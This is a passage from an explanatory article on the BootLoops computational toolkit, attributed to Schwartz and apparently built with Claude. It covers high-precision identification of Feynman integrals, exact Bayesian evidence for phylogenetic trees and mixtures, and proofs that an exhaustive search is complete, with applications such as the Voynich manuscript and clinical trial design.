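The list of constants still has to be complete and have no redundant entries. If it omits a constant that appears in the integral's closed form, there is no relation with small integer coefficients to find. If it contains both ln 2 and ln 4, the program will report that ln 4 = 2 ln 2 and give the integral a coefficient of zero.

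Under Schwartz's rules, a relation counts only if its coefficients are far smaller than those at which coincidental relations start to appear. The program must also find the same relation when run at a second working precision, and it must find a planted control, which is a relation deliberately built into a set of test numbers.

For the three-loop banana with equal masses, the search identified a boundary constant (the starting value for the differential equation) as 7ζ(3), where ζ(3) is the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …. Other constants may have no familiar name. When a search finds no relation below a stated size, the constant goes into the formula as an explicit integral, so the meaning of "closed form" is somewhat broader here than in calculus textbooks.

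### When solving the differential equation is better

Schwartz calls the bootstrap the constraint leg of his method. The other leg, integration, reduces the family to master integrals and solves their differential equations from an exactly known starting value. For the bubble, dividing the equation above by √(*s*(4 − *s*)) turns its left side into the derivative of √(*s*(4 − *s*)) *B*. One ordinary integration, with *B*(0) = 1, then gives the arctangent formula without sampling or guessing.

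The choice between the two depends mainly on whether a fit could work. An elliptic curve has two independent periods, but the maximal cut supplies only the first. If the normalisation of a master integral mixes both, no formula built from the first period with constant coefficients can match it at every energy, though a program might fit one to a few points. Claude therefore assigns each master integral to one leg before taking any samples.

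### The thirty-digit test

Claude tests a formula by comparing it with a separate numerical evaluation at held-out points, which were not used to derive it. The relative difference must be below 10<sup>−30</sup> at every held-out point. Points used in the fit are not enough, because a wrong formula can also match them. For the bubble, if the only sample was at *s* = 2, the wrong formula π*s*/4 would match it exactly, but at *s* = 1 it gives 0.785, while the integral is 1.209.

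Schwartz's standard for a finished Feynman integral has two further requirements:

- The result must be an explicit formula in declared letters, where each constant has a classical name or is a written-out integral that converges.
- A standalone program must be able to evaluate the formula at any energy and to any precision, using only high-precision arithmetic.

The formula must pass the comparison at two working precisions and must not use auxiliary-mass flow. Without these rules, someone could package a numerical solver as a "formula", and it would pass because it was being compared with itself.

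### What the probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> leaves out

Schwartz writes that the probability of two independently computed numbers agreeing to thirty digits by coincidence is about 10<sup>−30</sup>. This estimate is sound for accidental agreement, and probably cautious, since the formula has to agree at every held-out point. Trying many formulas doesn't change the conclusion, because even after a million wrong candidates, the chance that one of them would pass at a single point is only about 10<sup>−24</sup>.

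The estimate assumes that the comparison values are computed independently, but auxiliary-mass flow often supplies both these values and the samples for the fit. If a programming error made it calculate *B*<sub>2</sub> instead of *B*, the fit would produce a correct formula for *B*<sub>2</sub>, which is the wrong formula for the bubble. The comparison would still agree to thirty digits or three hundred. Comparing more digits does not reduce the probability of a bug or a misread diagram.

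The thirty-digit test could miss an error in reduction if the samples and the comparison values both came from the same faulty reduction. The Brief's *Why do shortcuts in Feynman integral calculations give conflicting answers?* (2026) summarises work by Zihao Wu and Yingxuan Xu on one way such errors arise. A common time-saving shortcut splits a reduction into smaller parts and drops terms that should vanish. Certain singularities keep some of these terms from vanishing, so different parts of the calculation give contradictory answers. Wu and Xu provide an algorithm that detects the problem.

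BootLoops has several safeguards against shared errors. The comparison values come from a separate reduction, and programs that share no code check the output of reductions. Before this, another program confirms that the family of integrals belongs to the intended diagram. The toolkit also keeps two public numerical programs, pySecDec and FIESTA, because they share no code with the rest. They rely on sampling and usually give only a few digits, far fewer than thirty. That is often enough to reveal an error, since a wrong mass or a missing factor normally changes the first few digits. The overview paper doesn't state which of the finished integrals were checked with these two programs.

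The objection is also weaker for some integrals than for others. If exact constraints fix a polylogarithmic formula without any samples, auxiliary-mass flow is used only in the final comparison, so the formula and the check come from different methods. For most of the harder shapes, the samples come from the periods, so the fit and the check are again separate. The risk is greatest when the formula needed samples from auxiliary-mass flow. In every case, the formula and the check start from the same description of the diagram, so a mistake there would affect both.

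Schwartz does not claim a symbolic proof and places this evidence in a tradition of high-precision identification that includes Stefano Laporta's calculation of a four-loop contribution to the electron's magnetism. Thirty correct digits give a physicist far more precision than any experiment requires, but a mathematician would still have to prove the formula before using it in a proof.

### The thirty integrals

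Schwartz reports thirty Feynman integrals with one to four loops that meet the standard. Twenty-four came from the bootstrap and six from the integration leg. The table groups them by the shape of the maximal cut, and its last column shows how many digits agreed in the independent check.

| Shape | Number | Examples | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 8 | Two-loop double box, one-loop pentagon | 66 to 112 |
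| Elliptic curve | 17 | Sunrise, kite, part of Higgs boson production | 37 to 308 |
| K3 surface | 2 | Three-loop bananas | 47 and at least 110 |
| Calabi–Yau threefold | 2 | Four-loop bananas | 45 and 116 |
| Sphere, with a K3 surface in a simpler part | 1 | Crossed box for the scattering of light by light | 33 to 72 |

For four of the integrals, Schwartz's table gives a different figure because it uses another kind of comparison. It lists at least 461 digits for the three-loop ladder, based on agreement with a formula in the literature, while the comparison with auxiliary-mass flow reaches 72 digits. It lists the massless double box as "exact" because its fractions match the published ones, while the numerical comparison reaches at least 89 digits.

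The remaining two are banana integrals in which the mass of one line equals the sum of the others. Their entries, 195 and 197 digits, are the precision to which ball arithmetic confirms the identification of the constants. The independent check against the differential equation from the reduction reaches 47 and 45 digits. All four still exceed the required 30 digits.

The crossed box in the last row shows that the maximal cut can be misleading. Its own cut is a sphere, which suggests polylogarithms, but one of the simpler integrals it depends on involves a K3 surface. Schwartz reports a proof that no polylogarithmic formula with the expected letters exists.

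Some of the thirty results are closely related. Half are for sunrise, kite, banana and ice-cream cone diagrams, with different masses or as different terms in the expansion in ε. Many formulas also apply only to particular masses. For example, the formula for one ice-cream cone with squared masses of 1, 2, 3 and 5 gives the dependence on energy but not on those masses. Another result, for the production of two W bosons from a quark and an antiquark, holds only along a single line through the possible energies and angles, so a full collider prediction would need more.

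Compared with those in other recent work, the BootLoops integrals are difficult more for their masses and geometry than for their number of particles. None has more than five external particles. Zhang's 2025 overview listed one-loop integrals as known for up to eight external particles, and two-loop integrals as mostly known for four and partly known for five. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *AI methods for the analytic computation of Feynman integrals*, report formulas for all two-loop integrals with six massless particles whose diagrams are planar, meaning that no lines cross. They also automate parts of the process that BootLoops automates, using machine learning to find the letters and an AI agent to choose convenient master integrals.

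Fifteen of the thirty integrals were already in the literature, including the four-loop banana with equal masses. Schwartz used the published formulas only for a final comparison, and all fifteen agreed. This is better evidence against a shared error than agreement to any number of digits, because other physicists derived those formulas in their own ways. But with only fifteen cases, a method that went wrong 18 percent of the time would still get them all right about once in twenty attempts. Claude may also have seen the published formulas in its training data, which could have helped it choose the right functions for these integrals but not for the new ones.

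Schwartz found no earlier calculation of the other fifteen, which include the kite with unequal masses and several contributions to light-by-light scattering. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent check of these formulas, or a correction to any of the thirty. *The three- and four-loop equal-mass sunset integrals and local Calabi–Yau fourfolds*, which appeared in the same month as BootLoops, expresses two integrals on the list through series that count curves in Calabi–Yau spaces. A physicist could compare those expressions with Schwartz's formulas. The most useful check of the new integrals would be for another group to compute them from the diagrams with its own code and compare even the first ten digits.

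## Computing the Bayesian evidence for a hypothesis exactly

The methods for Feynman integrals can also be used in statistics to calculate how strongly data support one hypothesis over another. Schwartz introduces this problem with a coin that lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of that particular sequence is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1/1024. For a biased coin, the probability depends on *x*, the unknown chance of heads on each toss.

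Bayesian statistics deals with the unknown bias by averaging over it. The average needs a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of *x* was before the tosses. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the average is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *x*<sup>8</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> d*x* = 1/495.

This is the Bayesian evidence for the biased coin. For any hypothesis with unknown parameters θ and prior π(θ), the evidence is

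*Z* = ∫ *P*(data | θ) π(θ) dθ.

The fair coin has no unknown parameter, so its evidence is 1/1024. The ratio of the two, called the Bayes factor, is about 2.1 in favour of a biased coin. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the flips, the probability that the coin is biased is now about two thirds. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below three is only weak evidence.

The average includes values of *x* that fit the data badly. The best-fitting bias, 0.8, makes the tosses 6.9 times as probable as a fair coin does, but most other values do much worse, so the average factor is only 2.1. Averaging therefore penalises flexible hypotheses. RevBayes' *Model Selection* (2015), a tutorial for a program that analyses evolutionary trees, explains that every extra parameter adds another prior to average over.

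The prior also affects the answer. If someone had assumed from the start that any bias would favour heads, so that *x* lay between 1/2 and 1, the same ten tosses would give a Bayes factor of 1981/495, or about 4.0. Both results are exact, but they are for slightly different hypotheses, so more digits would not help anyone choose between them.

### Counts in place of propagator powers

The coin's integrand contains one factor for each possible outcome, *x* for heads and 1 − *x* for tails, raised to the number of times that outcome occurred. Any data made up of counts lead to an integrand of this kind, as long as every outcome's probability is a polynomial in the unknown parameters. With a uniform prior, the evidence is then

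*Z* = ∫ *P*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)<sup>*u*<sub>1</sub></sup> *P*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)<sup>*u*<sub>2</sub></sup> ⋯ d*x*,

where *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of the first outcome and *u*<sub>1</sub> is how often it occurred. This is the general form of a Feynman integral from the previous section, with counts in place of the powers of the propagators.

Schwartz already knew that such integrals appear in cosmology and string theory. According to DeepTech深科技, Claude pointed out the connection to statistics. Part of this connection was older, since algebraic statisticians had written models in the same polynomial form and calculated small cases exactly. BootLoops adds the reduction and recurrence programs that physicists developed for much larger integrals.

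The evidence is easier to express than most Feynman integrals. Counts are never negative, so the coin's integrand multiplies out to a polynomial, and integrating a polynomial with rational coefficients from 0 to 1 always gives a rational number. The bubble integral, by contrast, has its polynomial in the denominator and integrates to an arctangent.

Reduction here links datasets whose counts differ by whole numbers. Suppose a coin has landed heads *k* times in *n* tosses, with a uniform prior on its probability of heads. One more head multiplies the evidence by (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and one more tail multiplies it by (*n* − *k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no data, the evidence is 1. Eight heads in a row bring it to 1/2 × 2/3 × ⋯ × 8/9, which is 1/9. Two tails then multiply it by 1/10 and 2/11, which gives 1/495 without evaluating an integral.

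Each multiplier is also the probability of the next result given the results so far. For example, after eight heads in ten tosses, the probability of another head is 9/12 by Laplace's rule of succession.

### From DNA to an integral

Biologists use the Bayesian evidence to work out how species are related. Their data are an alignment, a table with one row for each species and one column for each site, or position in the DNA. Each entry is the base (A, C, G or T) that the species has at that site.

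A tree that does not specify where the common ancestor belongs can connect humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans in three branching patterns, or topologies. Humans can pair with chimpanzees, gorillas or orangutans, and the remaining two species form the other pair. Each topology is a hypothesis whose unknown parameters are the lengths of five branches, one leading to each species and one joining the two pairs.

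Calculating the probability of an alignment requires a model of how DNA changes. Schwartz uses the Jukes–Cantor model, the simplest one, in which every site evolves independently and all changes from one base to another are equally likely. The length *t* of a branch is the expected number of changes per site along the branch. If *x* = *e*<sup>−4*t*/3</sup>, the probability that a base is the same at both ends of the branch is (1 + 3*x*)/4, and the probability of any particular different base is (1 − *x*)/4. A branch of length zero has *x* = 1, so the base cannot change. On a very long branch, *x* is close to 0 and all four bases are almost equally likely at the far end.

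The change of variable from *t* to *x* replaces exponentials with polynomials. Schwartz gives each branch an exponential prior with rate 4/3, which simplifies the integral further. Under this prior, the probability that a branch is longer than *t* is *e*<sup>−4*t*/3</sup>, which equals *x*. All values of *x* between 0 and 1 are therefore equally plausible, and the integral needs no extra factor for the prior.

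An illustration with two species, one branch and three sites is small enough to work out by hand. The species have the same base at two sites and different bases at the third. Leaving out the constant factor of 1/4 per site for the first species' base, the evidence is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ((1 + 3*x*)/4)<sup>2</sup> (1 − *x*)/4 d*x*.

Multiplying out the integrand gives (1 + 5*x* + 3*x*² − 9*x*³)/64. The integral of *x*<sup>*m*</sup> from 0 to 1 is 1/(*m* + 1), so the evidence is (1 + 5/2 + 1 − 9/4)/64, which equals 9/256. Every step uses only fractions, and a longer alignment changes only the number of terms.

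### Comparing three trees

With four species, the tree has two internal points where branches meet. These represent ancestors whose bases are unknown, so the probability of a column is a sum over all sixteen combinations of the two bases. Each term is a product of five branch probabilities. The result is a polynomial in *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>5</sub> in which no variable has a power higher than one.

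For example, suppose humans and chimpanzees have an A at a single site, while gorillas and orangutans have a C. Because no variable has a power above one, the polynomial's average is its value when every *x* is 1/2. At that value, a base stays the same along a branch with probability 5/8 and changes to each of the other three bases with probability 1/8. The sixteen terms add up to an evidence of 31/4096 for the tree that pairs humans with chimpanzees and 11/4096 for each of the other two trees.

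The Bayes factor is therefore 31/11, or about 2.8. If the three trees were equally plausible beforehand, their probabilities are now about 58, 21 and 21 percent. One site with this pattern is weak evidence, but a real alignment may contain hundreds of informative sites.

The shortcut of setting every *x* to 1/2 fails with a second site, because multiplying two polynomials produces squares. The Jukes–Cantor model treats the four bases alike, so a column's probability depends only on which species share a base. Four species have fifteen such patterns. Since the order of the columns doesn't matter, the evidence depends only on how many columns show each pattern.

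| | Feynman integral | Coin | Four-species tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables of integration | Parameters that replace the loop momenta | The bias *x* | One *x* for each of five branches |
| Polynomials | Read off from the diagram | *x* and 1 − *x* | Probabilities of the site patterns |
| Powers | Depend on how often each propagator appears | Numbers of heads and tails | Number of sites with each pattern |
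| One step of a recurrence | Changes a propagator's power | Adds a toss | Adds a site |

### Reconstructing a large fraction from remainders

The exact fraction soon becomes very long. Its largest possible denominator depends only on the counts, and for 100 sites and four species it has nearly 600 digits. Adding many fractions this long directly would be slow, because a processor can only handle whole numbers of up to about nineteen digits in a single operation.

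The program avoids this by calculating the whole sum modulo a prime number that fits in a single machine word, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. This also works for fractions. Modulo 7, for example, 4 can stand for 1/2, because 2 × 4 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1. The program repeats the calculation with other primes and combines the remainders using the Chinese remainder theorem.

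The two-species example shows how to recover the exact evidence from remainders. The terms have denominators from 1 to 4 and a common factor of 1/64, so 768 times the evidence must be a whole number. It must also lie between 0 and 768, because the evidence cannot exceed 1. Calculations modulo the primes 7, 11 and 13 give remainders of 6, 5 and 1 for this number. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with those remainders is 27, so the evidence is 27/768, which simplifies to 9/256. An alignment of 100 sites would need about thirty nineteen-digit primes.

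Schwartz requires two reconstructions from disjoint sets of primes to give the same fraction. An error in the calculation at one prime, or a set with too few primes, would almost certainly make them differ. A separate program also evaluates the original integral numerically to high precision and compares the result with the fraction.

This is stronger evidence for the fraction than the thirty-digit test is for a Feynman integral. The program derives the fraction through exact arithmetic, whereas the bootstrap often fits a proposed formula to numerical values, so the numerical comparison only checks for programming errors. But all these calculations start from the same site-pattern polynomials. If Claude wrote a polynomial incorrectly or miscounted the patterns, the two sets of primes and the numerical integral would all give the same wrong answer. A simple test of the polynomials is to check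 that the probabilities of all 256 possible columns add up to exactly 1.

Recurrences offer another way to calculate the evidence. For a tree, adding one site changes several linked integrals at once, so each step multiplies a list of values by a matrix instead of one value by a fraction. A finite set of master integrals again generates the rest, and Annihilator finds the recurrences.

### How Monte Carlo estimates compare

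The usual method in this field is Markov chain Monte Carlo. A program starts with one tree, proposes a small change to its branching or branch lengths, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new tree fits the data and the prior. Over a long run, it visits each tree in proportion to its probability. *Bayesian phylogenetic inference without sampling trees* (2019), a post from the Fred Hutch research centre in Seattle, notes that reviews so often define Bayesian tree-building by this technique that readers confuse the two.

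Sampling is popular because the number of topologies rises quickly, from 15 for five species to about two million for ten and more than 10<sup>20</sup> for twenty. *Accelerating Bayesian Phylogenetic Inference via Delayed Acceptance Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls the sum over all of them numerically prohibitive, and *PhylaFlow* (2026) notes that every topology also has its own continuous range of branch lengths. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the sum because it needs only the ratio between two trees to decide whether to accept a change.

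But the ratio doesn't give the evidence, so biologists need another method to estimate it. One is stepping-stone sampling, which uses a series of distributions that give the data increasing weight, from none to full. The program estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair and multiplies these estimates together. Errors in the estimates carry through to the product.

Such estimates can disagree noticeably. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) used simulated alignments, whose true tree was known, and estimated that tree's probability given the data in two ways. Counting how often the program MrBayes visited the tree gave an average negative log probability of 9.4, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 12,000. A calculation using stepping-stone sampling gave 8.9, or about one in 7,300. The researchers had wanted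 the log values to agree to within 0.1 and thought the approximations probably caused the gap. Counting is known to be biased in the direction of this difference, so the result does not show that stepping-stone sampling was wrong.

It also does not show that BootLoops could have settled the disagreement. Probabilities that small require thousands of possible topologies, far more than the fifteen for five species. Exact evidence could provide small test cases for the sampling programs. A researcher could run stepping-stone sampling on many four-species alignments, compare the estimates with the exact fractions, and check whether the reported error bars were large enough. Such comparisons have been hard to make because, according to the RevBayes tutorial, no exact solutions were known for models of this kind.

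On small problems where sampling works well, an exact calculation may not change the conclusion. Averaging *x*<sup>8</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> over 10,000 random biases gives the coin's Bayes factor to within about one percent, and a factor of 2.05 would lead to the same conclusion as 2.07. Exact values matter more when two trees have nearly the same evidence.

Sometimes two trees have exactly the same evidence. In the one-site example, gorillas and orangutans both have a C, so swapping their labels leaves the data unchanged but turns the tree that pairs humans with gorillas into the one that pairs humans with orangutans. The two trees must therefore tie, and exact arithmetic returns 11/4096 for both. A floating-point program may return two slightly different numbers, and sampling can show only that any difference is too small to detect. Such ties are most likely in short alignments, since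 a long one would need every relevant pair of counts to match. A biologist could also find them by checking the counts for symmetry, without calculating any evidence.

### Limits of the exact method

The evidence is an exact fraction for trees of four or five species under base-symmetric models with exponential priors. JaCK & Jill, the BootLoops program that computes it, handles four species under the Jukes–Cantor model and the Kimura model, which allows some changes between bases to be more common than others. Schwartz described the program in a companion paper with the biologists Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis. Lewis helped introduce stepping-stone sampling.

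Biologists often use more complicated models for real data, which may let some sites evolve faster than others or give each kind of change its own rate. For these models, JaCK & Jill returns proven upper and lower bounds on the evidence. The bounds show which of two trees has the higher evidence only if the two ranges do not overlap.

The amount of computation is the main practical limit for both kinds of answer, and it rises steeply with the number of species and of different rates. Multiplying out the integrand for 100 sites can produce about 10<sup>10</sup> terms with four species and 10<sup>14</sup> with five, because each additional species adds two branches. Recurrences can avoid the full expansion, but they also become harder to find as the number of variables grows. Schwartz gives no running times in the overview paper. Biologists often want to place dozens or hundreds of species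 on one tree, which is far too many for these calculations. Some existing methods assemble a large tree from many four-species trees, and exact evidence might be useful in those methods.

Another concern is that the convenient prior puts most of its weight on branches that are much too long for close relatives. An exponential distribution with rate 4/3 has a mean of 0.75 changes per site, and at that length only about 53 percent of bases are the same at both ends of a branch. Humans and chimpanzees share about 99 percent of their bases at aligned sites.

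A biologist can choose a different rate and still get an exact fraction. A rate of 10, for example, makes the average branch 0.1 changes long and multiplies the integrand by a power of *x*. In the two-species illustration, this changes the evidence from 9/256 (about 0.035) to 191/9044 (about 0.021). Part of this effect may cancel when topologies are compared, because every tree has the same prior on its branches, but the Bayes factor can still change. Trying several priors would show how much a conclusion depends on the choice, and exact arithmetic makes this easier to see because none of the differences can come from sampling noise.

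The Jukes–Cantor model assumes that sites evolve independently and that all changes are equally likely, which is not true of real DNA. If these assumptions favour the wrong tree, the exact evidence will favour it too. The overview paper leaves findings from real alignments to the companion papers, so it gives no case in which exact evidence changed biologists' view of a tree.

### Mixed populations

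The same approach can test whether data come from one population or from several, which statisticians model as a mixture. Suppose someone takes four coins from a bag and tosses each twice. Two coins land heads both times, and the other two land tails both times. The coins might all have the same unknown bias, or the bag might contain two kinds in an unknown proportion.

With uniform priors on every unknown, the evidence is 1/630 for one kind of coin and 223/47250 for two kinds. The Bayes factor is 223/75, or just under three, in favour of two kinds. Even this small illustration, which is not one of Schwartz's examples, requires averaging over three unknowns: the proportion and the two biases.

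The calculation is difficult because nobody knows which coin belongs to which kind. Four coins have sixteen possible assignments, and a hundred have 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. But coins with the same result are interchangeable, so the calculation only needs to track how many coins with each result are assigned to each kind. This leaves nine different terms for the four coins, and 2,601 for a hundred coins with fifty of each result.

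According to Schwartz, statisticians had for decades treated the evidence for such models as intractable. His program Mixalot calculates this evidence as a finite sum for discrete data, such as counts in categories, using a method that algebraic statisticians published in 2009. Continuous measurements, such as people's heights, repeat less often, so grouping identical values helps much less. The number of terms also rises quickly with the number of categories in the data or populations in the hypothesis.

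Other fields compare counts with similar models. In forest ecology, for example, the data are the numbers of trees of each species, and the likelihood follows an exact recurrence.

### Shared authorship

A text with more than one author can also be a mixture. Scholars who study disputed texts often count function words such as "the", "of" and "upon", because each writer tends to use them at a characteristic rate whatever the subject. Most studies try to assign the whole text to a single author. Schwartz instead treats each proposed division of the text among several authors as a separate hypothesis whose evidence has a closed form.

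His companion paper on this subject covers the *Federalist Papers*, Shakespeare and the Bible. The *Federalist Papers* are 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in support of the US Constitution, and historians have long disagreed about who wrote twelve of them. Rudman makes a case for collaboration in *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers* and notes that more than 100 researchers have studied the question with statistical or other non-traditional methods. A method that must choose between Hamilton and Madison cannot find that both wrote part of an essay.

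The overview paper does not report what the mixture method found for any of these texts. The results would also need careful interpretation, because word counts halfway between Hamilton's and Madison's usual rates could mean that each wrote half of an essay, that one revised the other's draft, or that one author wrote in an unusual style. The evidence can rank only explanations that someone has modeled. If the models differ only in how they divide the text between two authors, a change in one author's style may look like collaboration.

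## Listing every case, or proving that no solution exists

Ranking a few hypotheses is not enough when a question concerns every possible case, including those nobody has considered. Sampling can show that a case with a certain property exists by finding one, but it can't prove that none exists. Suppose a program draws a million cases at random from a billion and finds none with the property. Even if 3,000 of the billion had it, a sample of that size would miss them all about 5 percent of the time.

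A Markov chain is riskier still, because it moves from each case to a similar one. Schwartz points out that it can pass its usual checks but miss a cluster of solutions far from those it has visited. BootLoops therefore lists every case when their number is manageable. Mathematicians have accepted proofs of this kind since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through the cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map.

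### Proving that a list is complete

To prove that a list of cases is complete, a mathematician needs an identity that the full list satisfies but a partial list does not.

For example, suppose someone colours each corner of a square black or white, and counts two colourings as the same type if a rotation turns one into the other. There are sixteen colourings and four rotations (including the one that moves nothing). Give each type a weight of 1 divided by the number of rotations that leave it unchanged. The weights must add up to 16/4, or 4, and this total is known before any types are listed.

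| Type | Rotations that leave it unchanged | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| All white | 4 | 1/4 |
| All black | 4 | 1/4 |
| One black corner | 1 | 1 |
| One white corner | 1 | 1 |
| Two neighbouring black corners | 1 | 1 |
| Two opposite black corners | 2 | 1/2 |

The six weights add up to 4, so the list is complete. Without the last type, the total would be only 3½. A duplicate entry could hide an omission by raising the total back to 4, so a program also has to check that all entries are different.

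Siegel's mass formula does the same for lattices. A lattice is a grid of points that repeats in every direction, like the corners of the squares on an endless chessboard. Two lattices belong to the same genus if, after a suitable relabelling of their points, their formulas for squared distance agree modulo every whole number, but they can still have different shapes. Each shape has a weight of 1 divided by its number of symmetries. The formula, which Carl Ludwig Siegel published in 1935, gives the total weight of a genus without a list of its shapes.

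One genus consists of the sixteen-dimensional lattices that have one point per unit of volume and in which the squared distance between any two points is an even whole number. Siegel's formula gives a total weight of 691/*M*, where *M* is 277,667,181,515,243,520,000. Mathematicians know two lattices in this genus, with weights of 286/*M* and 405/*M*. These weights add up to 691/*M*, so the genus contains no other lattices.

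The mass formula also works for much longer lists. In *The 167889 Even Lattices of Rank 18 and Discriminant 163*, Elkies built all the lattices of one eighteen-dimensional genus from smaller pieces, then used the formula to verify that the list of 167,889 was complete.

### String flux vacua

Schwartz's main example of a complete list comes from string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and needs ten dimensions of space and time. We observe only four, so physicists suppose that the other six form a shape too small to see. Numbers called moduli describe the shape's size and proportions. If nothing fixed their values, the moduli would appear as massless particles that no experiment has found.

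Fluxes can hold them in place. These resemble magnetic fields that pass through the holes of the small shape, and their strengths come in whole-number steps. The possible choices form a lattice, and each point is a candidate vacuum, meaning a possible universe with its own particles and forces. *The tadpole conjecture at large complex-structure* (Plauschinn, 2021) lists well-known estimates of the number of vacua in string theory, which range from 10<sup>500</sup> to 10<sup>272,000</sup>.

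No computer could list that many string vacua, so an exhaustive search has to be limited to one shape with a finite number of allowed fluxes. Physicists usually examine vacua one at a time. This can find a flux that fixes every modulus, but only a complete list can show that none exists. The BootLoops program Terrier makes this list in exact whole-number arithmetic and uses Siegel's formula to prove that it is complete.

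The overview paper gives no result for any particular shape. It also does not explain how a formula for the total weight of a genus of lattices can certify a list of points within one lattice, which is a different problem. Each flux on a finished list still needs a calculation to show whether it fixes the moduli. Grimm and van de Heisteeg explain in *Exact flux vacua, symmetries, and the structure of the landscape* that this calculation normally means minimising an energy function with infinitely many corrections. They used symmetries to obtain exact results, including a full set of vacua of one type in F-theory, a version of string theory.

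### What a planted control tests

A proof of completeness assumes that the program does what the proof describes, but a bug can make the program skip part of the search without an error message. When there is an identity like Siegel's, the missing weight will normally reveal the gap. A second program with a different algorithm is another good check, since the two lists must match.

A search that finds nothing has no weights to add up. Suppose a mathematician proves that any solution to an equation must be a whole number below a million, and a program meant to try them all finds none. A bug might have made the program skip every number between 500,000 and 600,000. To check, someone can change the equation so that 512,345 is a solution, then run the same program again. A program with that bug would miss this known solution, which is called a planted control.

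The control tests the program but not the mathematician's proof. If the proof is wrong and the equation has a solution at three million, the program will find every planted solution below a million and still miss the real one. Catching that mistake requires checking the proof itself.

The fewer cases a bug skips, the more controls are needed to detect it. If a bug makes the program skip a tenth of the cases, fifty randomly placed controls will expose it 99.5 percent of the time, but if it skips one case in a hundred, they will expose it only about 39 percent of the time. Schwartz asks for controls of the same kind and size as the real targets, which matters because some bugs affect only large cases.

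### The Voynich manuscript

Schwartz applies the same rule to the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book that nobody can read. It has 240 pages and about 38,000 words in an unknown script, with drawings of people, plants and astrological symbols, according to Ancient Herald's *Medieval Voynich manuscript pages bound out of order* (2026). People have proposed many explanations of what kind of text it is, which Schwartz calls readings. He writes each reading as a probability model, fits it to some of the pages and tests it on the rest.

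A reading that fails on the withheld pages may be wrong, but the test may also be too weak to detect a correct one. Suppose the proposed reading is Latin in a certain cipher. A researcher could take a real Latin book about plants, cut it to 38,000 words, put it into that cipher and run the same test. The manuscript's failure counts against the reading only if the test detects the Latin in the enciphered book. Even then, the result applies only to ciphers like the one the researcher used.

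This rule is useful because recent sources support both a cipher and a meaningless text. IFLScience's *Is This How The Voynich Manuscript Was Made* reports research suggesting that a cipher could have produced the text. *A Generative Grammar Underlying the Voynich Manuscript, the Pastiche Hypothesis* (2026) argues instead that the book imitates the medical and botanical works of its time and is unlikely to contain natural language. Part of its argument is that ordinary writing almost never has eight words in a row with the same first letter. But a cipher can change first letters, so to rule out disguised text, the researchers would have to show that enciphered books lack such runs as well. In the blog post *Not Deciphering The Voynich Manuscript*, rba (2026) also calls the text meaningless but concedes that the evidence falls short of the modern standard for proving a fabrication.

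The choice of withheld pages could affect the results. Anderson (2026) notes in *This Mysterious Medieval Manuscript Has Stumped Scholars for Well Over a Century* that several scribes probably wrote the book. If most of the withheld pages came from a scribe with different habits, a correct reading might fail on them. In a study published on 19 October 2026, Lisa Fagin Davis and Colin Layfield argued that whoever bound the pages put them in the wrong order. A wrong order would affect any model in which the text runs on from one page to the next, but not one that only counts words.

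In the overview paper, Schwartz states the rule but not which readings passed or failed, leaving the findings to a companion paper, *How the Voynich Manuscript was written*. As of early December 2026, no Voynich specialist appears to have published an assessment of the companion paper.

### Clinical trials without simulation

Some lists are useful because adding up the probabilities of the cases in them gives an answer. Before a drug trial begins, its designers need to know its type I error rate, the probability of approving a drug that doesn't work well enough, and its power, the probability of approving a drug that does. For adaptive trials, which can change course as results come in, designers usually estimate both from a few thousand simulated trials.

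A small two-stage drug trial shows how an exact calculation works. Doctors treat ten patients and stop if fewer than two respond. Otherwise, they treat nineteen more and recommend the drug for further study if at least six of the 29 respond. There are about 537 million possible sequences of results for 29 patients, but the decision depends only on the number of responses in each stage, so it is enough to add up the probabilities of the pairs of counts that lead to a recommendation. Suppose a drug with a response rate of 10 percent is not worth pursuing. At that rate, the total is 4.71 percent, which is the type I error rate. At a response rate of 30 percent, the total is 80.5 percent, which is the power.

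With 5,000 simulated trials, the estimate of the error rate would typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. Regulators often want this rate at or below 5 percent, and about one such simulation in six would put the design above that limit by chance. A million simulated trials would reduce the typical error to about 0.02 points, which is easy for a design this simple but can be slow for a complicated one.

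Schwartz says that many designs reduce to finite sums like this one or to integrals with only a few variables, for which a program can give proven bounds. The same way of grouping cases, called dynamic programming, finds the best cut points for Medicare's star ratings. For trials, the exact answer still depends on the assumed response rate. If the ineffective drug actually helps 12 percent of patients, the error rate will be higher than 4.71 percent.

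### The anisotropic Watson integral

Sometimes the cases are formulas, and there are infinitely many of them. A program can't try each one, so showing that none works takes a theorem. The overview paper reports one such result, about a random walk in three dimensions.

Imagine a walker on an endless cubic grid. At each step, the walker moves to a neighbouring point along one of the three axes, with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* that add up to 1. Forward and backward are equally likely. The anisotropic Watson integral is

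*W*(*w*) = (1/π³) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>π</sup> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>π</sup> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>π</sup> dθ<sub>1</sub> dθ<sub>2</sub> dθ<sub>3</sub> / (*w* − *a* cos θ<sub>1</sub> − *b* cos θ<sub>2</sub> − *c* cos θ<sub>3</sub>).

"Anisotropic" means that the three directions need not be equally likely. Expanding the integral in powers of 1/*w* gives

*W*(*w*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>/*w* + *p*<sub>1</sub>/*w*² + *p*<sub>2</sub>/*w*³ + …,

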